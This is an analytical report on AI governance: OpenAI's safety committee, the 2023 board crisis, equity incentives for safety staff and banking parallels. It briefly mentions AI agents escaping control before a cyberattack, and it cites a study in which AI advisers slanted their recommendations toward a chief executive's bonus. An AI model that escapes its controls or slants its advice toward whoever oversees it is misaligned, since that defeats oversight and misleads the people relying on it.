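OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the formal power to veto releases, but it's much less certain that its members could use it against a determined chief executive. They serve part-time, company leaders brief them on each major model, and in a serious dispute they would need staff and investors to accept their decision.

### What a committee needs

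On Calder's second chart, the safety head reports to a board committee. Suppose the committee has four members, each with a full-time job elsewhere. On the Wednesday before the launch, the safety head tells them the cyber tests are incomplete, while the chief executive says the model is ready.

To act, the committee has to hear from her directly. If her report goes through the chief executive, he can shorten it, soften it or hold it until Monday night. At least one member also needs to know enough about cyberattacks to judge whether the missing tests matter. Otherwise the members will probably side with whichever of the two they know better.

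Committee members also need time to read the test report. At 20 pages an hour, a member would need 15 hours before Tuesday to read a 300-page report. If the committee had two analysts of its own, they could follow the tests for weeks beforehand, and members could spend those hours on the few results in dispute.

Under a default-launch rule, a committee too busy to finish reading approves models by running out of time.

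The chief executive might also refuse to obey. The committee could then, as a last resort, ask the full board to dismiss him, but the threat only works if he thinks the board could make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within a week.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the legal right to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business. Microsoft, the largest investor in the business, had no seat on the board.

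In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to judge whether those processes worked. The dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements would fit that description. Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses at the 2026 trial, including a director who had voted for the dismissal, suggested that OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission.

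Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That's a fair reason not to expect a board review, but the company's description of a release had again determined who heard about it beforehand.

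The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. This is the best evidence on Altman's side, but the new directors who commissioned the review had replaced the ones he fell out with, and outsiders can't check the summary against the full findings.

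At the trial, Musk's lawyer told Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman maintained he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson".

### Why the directors couldn't make it stick

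Within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

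The directors kept their legal power throughout. They could have refused the deal, but they might then have controlled a company with very few employees. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable because employees could move there together. Many employees also had shares they hoped to sell soon, which may have mattered as much as loyalty to Altman.

OpenAI's need for money also gave investors influence. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise what the company needed, Axios reported. If he's right, a board that drives investors away loses the money it needs to pursue its mission.

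Another reading is that the directors used a strong power badly. They gave staff almost no explanation, so employees who might have sympathized had little reason to support them. WilmerHale found that the board had acted hastily, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Toner answered that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known. Both accounts could be true. Directors may lose the chance to act if they consult staff and investors first, but acting in secret may leave them without support.

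Delaying a launch is also far less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, and hundreds of employees are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay. A committee is therefore more likely to use its veto if it can delay a release without first removing anyone. It would have to consider dismissal, and risk the staff revolt that OpenAI's board faced in November 2023, only if the chief executive defied it.

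### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, after a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, Altman left and the SSC became an independent board committee. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members OpenAI named were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US military's Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

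OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. It also promised committee members regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This contact gives the committee a second source of information, but a weaker one if managers choose the representatives. Since July 2026, those representatives may also have been working for an executive responsible for research.

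The committee's powers became more than company policy in October 2025, when OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In return, they agreed not to object to OpenAI turning its for-profit business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company and the sole right to appoint its directors.

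The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms for the committee:

- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The chair can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get.
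- If the Foundation and the company disagree about the staff or resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar power to halt releases. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an interview from the following week, Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

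A release that needs a committee's approval waits until the committee gives it, while a release that the committee can only halt goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The California agreement includes both powers, and the details are in a contract that OpenAI hasn't published. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" action, so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends.

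### The mission-only rule

On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

This is stricter than the usual duty of a company director, and it gives an SSC member a good answer to a colleague who complains that a delay will upset investors. But it doesn't require directors to be cautious. A director could sincerely argue that an early release helps humanity by speeding up medical research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Someone who wants the launch for commercial reasons can make the same arguments, and the other directors have no reliable way to tell whether the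 person making them is sincere.

As the California agreement describes it, the rule applies to directors and committee members, but the chief executive or his designee makes launch decisions. Altman is a director, so he has to follow the rule when the board decides a safety question. It isn't clear that he has to follow it when he decides the same question in his role as chief executive, or that a designee who isn't a director ever has to.

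California can take a dispute about the agreement to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement on its own. The 2023 directors had no such outside support. OpenAI has to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority, but it doesn't need his permission.

Musk had asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. After losing, he said he planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), so the structure behind these commitments could still be challenged.

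### Has the committee delayed anything?

In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

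Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does something, because he gave it in court and the company could have contradicted him. His point about requests for data is especially useful because it implies that those releases waited for the committee's final review. OpenAI may therefore operate something close to default-hold at board level, although its published rules don't clearly require it.

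Kolter's testimony is weaker evidence about what would happen if the committee and the company disagreed. It isn't known which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A delay could mean a two-day wait for a missing table or a two-month wait for better safeguards. He also said that the committee "requested" the delays, although the agreements let it require them. He may have been using a polite word for an order, or the committee may never have had to give one.

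The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that its members asked only for what they expected to get, which is the self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole warn about. Outsiders couldn't tell which until the committee asked for something the executives had strong reason to resist.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

Most of the Foundation's directors also run the company they are supposed to control. The table combines the SSC's membership with Not For Private Gain's list of directors' business ties, which was drawn up before Paul Christiano joined. We assume his arrival is the only change to the committee since September 2024.

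| Foundation director | On the company's board? | On the SSC? | Business tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Observer only | Chair | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer only | Yes | Joined after the list |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, a major customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Bret Taylor | Yes, chair | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
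| Sam Altman | Yes | No | OpenAI's chief executive, with investments in partners and suppliers |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs BNY, a customer |

Nine of the 11 directors serve on both boards, as do three of the SSC's five members. If the SSC ordered a halt and the company refused, the Foundation could remove the company's directors, but nine of the people making that decision would be deciding on their own removal.

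OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap keeps its mission and commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a director who attends the company's board meetings knows about a launch months in advance, whereas one who serves only on the Foundation might hear about it late. But Kolter gets the same information as an observer, without a vote on the company's business, and OpenAI could have made every Foundation director an observer on the same terms.

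The business ties are more of a problem for the full board than for the committee, where D'Angelo is the only member with one on the list. Customers may also want careful launches. A bank, for example, has good reason to dislike an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. But its chief executive may also want the newest model quickly and on good terms, and may prefer not to quarrel with an important supplier.

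Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of their appointments. He may therefore know more than most directors about challenging people who want to take risks, but an appointment that brings useful experience can also bring a conflict of interest.

The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the company's board decide who meets that standard. In October 2025, OpenAI didn't respond when the news site CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

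### Staff and sources of its own

When the agreements came out, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain, which Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence that the committee had hired any. The Foundation had no chief executive. It had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced worked mostly on grants and general operations.

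At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and Taylor indicated that it didn't. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The advocacy groups see this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten that the Foundation's job is to oversee the company. That may be too harsh, because the question was about research, which the SSC doesn't have to do. But the committee needs people who can read a test report and notice what is missing, and the company's own employees are a poor substitute if their managers want to launch.

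Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board makes the final decision about what resources it reasonably needs. If the committee lacks analysts, the Foundation's board shares the blame with the company, because the board could insist on them. However, nine of its 11 members would be making that demand of a company whose board they also sit on.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the agents' escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack or about the two employees' warning. After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation, but the company had already made the most important decisions, such as resuming the cyber tests on 7 July. A committee that concentrates on launches might not have heard about those decisions even if everyone had followed the rules.

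Employees could fill some of these gaps if they felt safe doing so. After the attack, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC and two other bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote that until then they had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly. The letter is their side of a dispute, and they deny being behind a leak to The Information. But their warning matters to the committee whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to contact a director.

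The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November could become another source of information for the SSC. According to ITPro, they will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Their work would help the committee most if they reported to it directly, without OpenAI's managers editing the findings first.

### Did Christiano's appointment meet the requirement?

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has since advised the US government on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role.

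The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. His appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair.

California's version is less clear, because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair ("NFP" is the nonprofit). Christiano counts if "current" means someone who is a director when the deadline arrives, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. *Our structure* fits the October 2025 reading better, since OpenAI promised there that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. But the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, which is very critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

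Adding Christiano left nine of 11 directors, or 82 percent, on both boards. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have made the overlap only slightly smaller, at eight of 10, or 80 percent. The critics' complaint that OpenAI did the minimum is fair on the numbers, but Christiano's expertise probably matters more to the committee than those two percentage points.

His views also make him unlikely to approve releases without scrutiny. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk over the next year, and 15 percent over three years, that rapidly improving AI leads to a catastrophic and permanent loss of human control. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the SSC's other members and OpenAI's leaders took the issue seriously, and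 said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He thought outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior they can verify.

### Who approved Astra?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first Critical model, on 3 September 2026. Christiano wasn't yet on the committee; OpenAI announced his appointment six days later.

In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) writes that the SSC makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. This is consistent with the approval right in the California agreement, but harder to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring and leaves the decision to the chief executive.

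It isn't publicly known whether the committee voted on Astra, asked for changes or let the executives' decision stand. Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's accidents, and OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety. Publishing the date and result of the committee's decision would reveal very little about its discussions or the safety evidence. There are good reasons to keep those private, since members may speak more freely behind closed doors and the evidence may help attackers.

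### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to protect its board from capture by letting outsiders choose some of the directors. These outsiders are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. They have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares whose main power is to elect directors. They were to elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. Their early choices included Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Christiano was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024.

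The trust can't veto a launch. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. If they decided to deploy it, they had to tell the board and the trust before the launch. The trustees would therefore have known about a risky launch in advance, but they could only have objected, or later elected directors who would be stricter with the chief executive.

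If Calder had such a trust, it wouldn't help the safety head much between Wednesday and Tuesday, but it might help over several years, because the chief executive couldn't fill the board with people he expected to agree with him. OpenAI's SSC can act on a single release, but a board made up mostly of the company's own directors controls its membership. A developer could combine the two arrangements by letting independent trustees choose the members of a committee with a veto.

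A trust could still lose a dispute like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, since the directors it elected would depend on staff and investors as much as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic described this as a failsafe and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but it didn't give the figures in its announcement. The provision is a sensible precaution against reckless or incompetent trustees, but shareholders could also use it against trustees whose only fault was making decisions that cost them money.

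A stock-market listing could change who holds those votes. Public investors might care more about the next quarter's revenue than the company's early backers did. But thousands of scattered shareholders would find it harder to form a large majority than a few big investors. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would keep the same terms if it went public.

The same uncertainty affects OpenAI, which is reportedly planning a listing for 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the SSC's contract would survive. Under the California agreement, the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to any material reduction in those shares' rights. If he objected, he would probably have to go to court to stop the reduction.

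## Does pay bias the people who decide?

Many people who decide whether to release an AI model own shares in the company that built it. They may lose money if they delay the release, while people outside the company may suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model. Research on bank staff suggests that incentives like these change how professionals judge risk, though there is little direct evidence from AI developers.

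### What AI developers pay

When Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it had to publish more about pay than its private competitors do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received nearly $18 million in 2025, including $654,167 in salary, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). He already owned far more than that. The table's figures come from the prospectus, as reported by NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

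| Role at Anthropic | Cash per year | Company shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Salary of $1.38 million since July 2026 | About 245 million, including some options |
| Outside director | $100,000, plus $30,000 for chairing a committee | An award worth $325,000 each year from 2027 |
| Trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | $400,000, plus $25,000 for the chair | None allowed |

Pay is least likely to bias the trustees, who elect most of Anthropic's board, because it can't depend on the company's profits or actions. Anthropic does give shares to its directors, including the two whom The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names as members of the board's safety and risk committee. One of them, Vas Narasimhan, also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, so he is well placed to make executives' pay depend partly on safety.

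Anthropic's staff hold a lot of equity too. Their options and those of other holders were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and many can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. An employee reviewing a model shortly before that later sale would have a particular reason to dislike a delay that might lower the share price.

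OpenAI is still private, so most of its pay figures come from reporters. Its stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each (Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*). OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion more in August 2026, according to a Russian technology site (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*).

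These sales leave employees with less to lose if the company's value later falls, and may make it easier for them to resign in protest. OpenAI is preparing its own listing and filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Altman later ruled out going public that year, partly because of concerns about AI safety (SmartAsset, *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*).

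OpenAI's two most senior executives have reported very different stakes in the company. Greg Brockman testified that his was worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day*. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that's still true, Altman, who makes the release decisions, gains nothing directly from a higher share price, though he has other reasons to want a launch, including his reputation and his investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

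Much less is known about safety staff. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in 2025 at $555,000 a year plus an undisclosed amount of equity. It isn't publicly known what Saachi Jain earns, who sets her pay, or whether any developer gives its safety staff bonuses for launches. Google, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI, so a delay to one model probably has less effect on the wealth of safety staff who own shares in them.

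### What a six-week delay costs the safety head

Pay can influence a release decision when the people deciding hold shares that lose value after a delay, earn bonuses for launches or growth, or depend on the launch's owner for promotion. Elon Musk's award at SpaceX, which now also develops the Grok models, is an extreme example of pay tied to growth. The company has promised him extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026).

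Suppose Calder is worth $500 billion and its safety head owns $10 million of its shares. She wants to delay a launch by six weeks and expects the delay to cut Calder's value by 1 percent, which would cost her $100,000. If Calder launches now and the model causes a disaster, the company will lose half its value and outsiders will suffer $1 trillion of damage. She would lose $5 million, or 0.0004 percent of the $1.25 trillion total loss.

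If the delay makes the disaster 1 percentage point less likely, it saves her $50,000 on average, which is less than she loses by asking for it. The same delay saves everyone together $12.5 billion on average and costs Calder's shareholders $5 billion (leaving out what customers lose by waiting). For her to break even, the delay would have to reduce the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for everyone together.

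More generally, the delay pays for her if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than

$$\frac{d}{L}+\frac{B}{LE}$$

Here $d$ is the share of the company's value that the delay destroys, $L$ is the share that a disaster would destroy, $E$ is the value of her equity and $B$ is any bonus she loses by delaying. The first term is the same for every shareholder, however many shares they own. Giving her more equity makes the bonus matter less, but her calculation still leaves out the harm to outsiders.

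The table shows how much the delay must reduce the chance of disaster under different pay arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost of delay | Loss in a disaster | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million of equity | $100,000 | $5 million | 2 points |
| The same, plus a $100,000 launch bonus | $200,000 | $5 million | 4 points |
| She sells four-fifths of her equity before the disaster | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 points |
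| She risks losing unvested equity by objecting | $400,000 | $5 million | 8 points |
| Fixed cash pay, with no equity or bonus | Nothing | Nothing | No financial interest |
| Everyone together | $5 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.4 points |

Equity that vests over many years, with full ownership gained in stages, helps with the problem in the third row because she can't sell before the consequences of a launch become clear. She may also worry less about the delay itself, because investors could forget a six-week wait within a year. If the lasting loss to Calder were only 0.1 percent, she would break even on the delay at 0.2 points instead of 2. This is the best argument that long-held equity favors caution, although the figure for everyone together would also fall, to 0.04 points.

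But vesting also makes her more dependent on the person who can dismiss her. In the fourth row, $6 million of her equity hasn't vested, and she thinks objecting adds 5 percentage points to her chance of losing both her job and that equity. This risk costs her $300,000 on average, three times what she loses from the fall in the share price. A long vesting period is therefore a poor way to protect a safety head who reports to the head of product.

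Calder could reduce this risk by letting its safety head keep some unvested equity if it dismisses her without good cause. Financial Express reports that Anthropic gives its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, a similar right, along with a year's salary. It isn't publicly known whether any developer gives its safety head the same protection.

On Calder's second chart, she answers to a board committee, so the head of product couldn't threaten her bonus or unvested shares. Her remaining equity would still give her a shareholder's financial interest in the delay decision, unless the committee also replaced it with cash. Committee members who own shares have the same bias, though usually with less money involved. A director who had received three of Anthropic's annual awards would hold stock worth about $975,000 when awarded, and a 1 percent fall from that value would cost him less than $10,000.

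The amounts are far larger for founders. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. At that price, a 1 percent fall would cost him about $235 million. He and the other founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026)). His pledge reduces what he would personally lose from a delay and from a disaster by the same proportion. He might also want the share price to stay high for the sake of the charities.

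One way to make shareholders care about harm to outsiders is to make the company pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at leading AI developers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and proposes that governments require these companies to insure against catastrophes. If Calder's premium fell when it tested for longer, the delay would cost its shareholders less. For this to work, insurers would have to price a disaster that has never happened, which would be difficult.

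### Do incentives change how people judge risk?

A more realistic worry is that the money affects how dangerous the test results look to safety heads, since few of them would do this sum before a meeting. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) tested something similar with experienced loan officers from commercial banks in India. The officers reviewed real loan applications and made 14,675 decisions under pay schemes that the researchers assigned. Some earned money for each loan they approved, some only if an approved loan performed well, and others also faced a penalty if a loan went bad.

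Officers paid for volume approved more loans, but of lower average quality, which reduced the bank's profit per loan by up to 5 percent of the median loan size. Officers who faced rewards and penalties checked applications more carefully and raised profit per loan by up to 3.5 percent, with only a small fall in lending. Both figures are relative to officers who were paid only if their loans performed.

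Paying officers for volume also led them to rate loans as safer in their written risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the quality of the loan. Cole and colleagues note that a bank could end up with a worse set of loans that looked less risky on paper. If the same thing happened at Calder, the safety report itself would be biased, and the board would receive a reassuring report with no objection to discuss.

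The experiment is good evidence about cause and effect because the researchers chose which officers got which pay scheme. It also suggests that hiring conscientious people is only a partial solution. Some personality traits made officers check more carefully in general but had little effect on how they responded to money. Officers paid for volume still didn't approve everything, perhaps because they cared about their reputations. A safety tester who believes people could die might resist the money more than someone reviewing a small business loan.

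Deferring officers' payments by three months reduced careful checking by 5 to 14 percent, but it also weakened the harmful effect of paying for volume. In a model by Inderst, forcing banks to defer bonuses can improve or worsen the quality of their loans, depending on the circumstances. Calder would probably do better to abolish a launch bonus than to defer it for three years.

The third channel, promotion by the launch's owner, is harder to study. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found a related effect in AI models acting as advisers. Models that reported to a chief executive were more likely to recommend cutting investment when the cut would raise short-term earnings and so increase his bonus. General warnings about conflicts of interest didn't eliminate the effect, but it disappeared when the bonus depended on a measure that the decision couldn't change.

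The models had no salary or promotion to gain, so their behavior isn't evidence of how people respond to either. But it suggests that a developer can't remove the bias just by replacing human reviewers with AI. If Calder's head of product asks a model to summarize the safety evidence, the summary may favor the conclusion that helps his bonus, even if no one asked for that.

High pay can also discourage people from speaking to outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists employees' wish to keep well-paid jobs as one reason they might withhold information from reviewers checking whether a company follows its safety rules. OpenAI's old exit agreements created a similar pressure by putting departing employees' shares at risk if they criticized the company.

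### How banks pay the people who check risks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, adopted principles for pay at large banks. Under these principles, banks should pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and enough to reflect the importance of their role. For example, a compliance officer who checks a trading desk shouldn't earn a larger bonus because the desk had a profitable year.

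European Union law makes similar rules binding. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, control staff can earn variable pay for meeting the objectives of their own function, but not for the results of the business they check. The board's remuneration committee directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, most of control staff's pay should be fixed.

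These rules deal well with launch bonuses but less well with equity. A compliance officer can own shares in a large bank and have little stake in one trading desk, because the desk contributes only a small part of the bank's profits. At a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the next flagship model may account for much of the expected growth. A safety head with ordinary company shares would then have a large stake in the product she checks, even if her bonus met every banking rule.

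### Would safety staff without shares have less influence?

Calder could pay its safety head only in cash, but her colleagues might then see her as less important than executives whose shares have made them rich. She might also leave for a research job that offers equity, or be lenient with the people who could offer her such a job, as in Landier and colleagues' model.

Some evidence from mortgage lending suggests that a risk manager's pay matters. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime loans that lenders could sell to investors, which gave the lenders less reason to check borrowers carefully. They compared loans that were easier to sell with loans that were harder to sell for reasons largely unrelated to the borrowers' quality. They also found that loans defaulted less often at lenders where the risk manager received a larger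 share of the pay going to the five best-paid executives.

That finding is about relative pay, and doesn't show that risk managers need equity. It's also a correlation. A well-run bank may both pay its risk manager well and lend carefully, without the pay causing the careful lending. Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, which is a reason not to assume that official pay rules would improve decisions. Other researchers have studied the risk officer's rank instead of her pay.

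An AI developer could avoid some of this trade-off by paying safety staff in cash what their equity would have been worth. For the roughly 200 people working on safety at OpenAI, this would cost about $300 million a year at the company's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock per employee, or around 0.6 percent of the $50 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reportedly disclosed to investors (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)). OpenAI could probably afford this, even though senior staff might cost much more. However, many employees would rather have shares that could multiply in value.

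### Bonuses for safety

A developer could instead reward people for making products safer. Rewarding good outcomes worked in Cole and colleagues' experiment because the bank could see which loans went bad. Calder can't base bonuses on whether disasters happen, because they should be so rare that most annual bonuses would reward only luck. If it measured something else, such as the number of tests completed or reports filed, staff could earn the bonus by producing a lot of paperwork. Paying for each delayed launch would encourage pointless objections.

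Microsoft has tried tying executive pay to cybersecurity. In April 2024, a US government review board criticized the company's security culture after hackers linked to China broke into officials' email accounts. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus. The board's compensation committee would judge each executive's performance on security.

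Microsoft's pay report that autumn showed that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63 percent, to $79.1 million, mostly because of stock awards. The bonus cut of about $5.5 million was much smaller than his gain from Microsoft's growth.

It's hard to tell whether the new bonuses improved security. In July 2025, hackers broke into many organizations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier update hadn't fully fixed. The scheme may still have helped, since there might have been more failures without it, and executives may have spent more on security because their bonuses depended on it. But outsiders can't see the detailed targets, so they can't tell whether executives earned the money by fixing weaknesses or by completing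 a list of tasks. An AI developer that copied the scheme could publish the targets and have someone outside management check the results before the committee paid anyone.

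## What do banks and auditors show about reporting lines?

Banking and internal auditing are the two fields where researchers have measured the effect of reporting lines. Some researchers compared banks whose chief risk officers reported to different people. Others ran experiments in which auditors reported a risk to either management or the board. The bank studies give mild support for having risk officers report to the board, but in one experiment auditors played risks down when they reported to the board.

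### Did banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They read the companies' filings from 1994 to 2009 and combined six facts into an index:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer for the whole business
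- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The index's weights come from principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination that best captures how the companies differ. The index leaves out whom the risk officer reported to, so it's evidence about rank, pay and board attention, which often go with an independent reporting line but aren't the same thing.

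Ellul and Yerramilli compared the scores with each company's tail risk, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. That fall averaged 4.7 percent across the sample. A company that scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) before the financial crisis had about 11 percent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5 to 13 percent less tail risk, depending on the method. For an average company, that would be a useful but modest reduction, from a bad-day loss of 4.7 percent to one of 4.1 to 4.4 percent.

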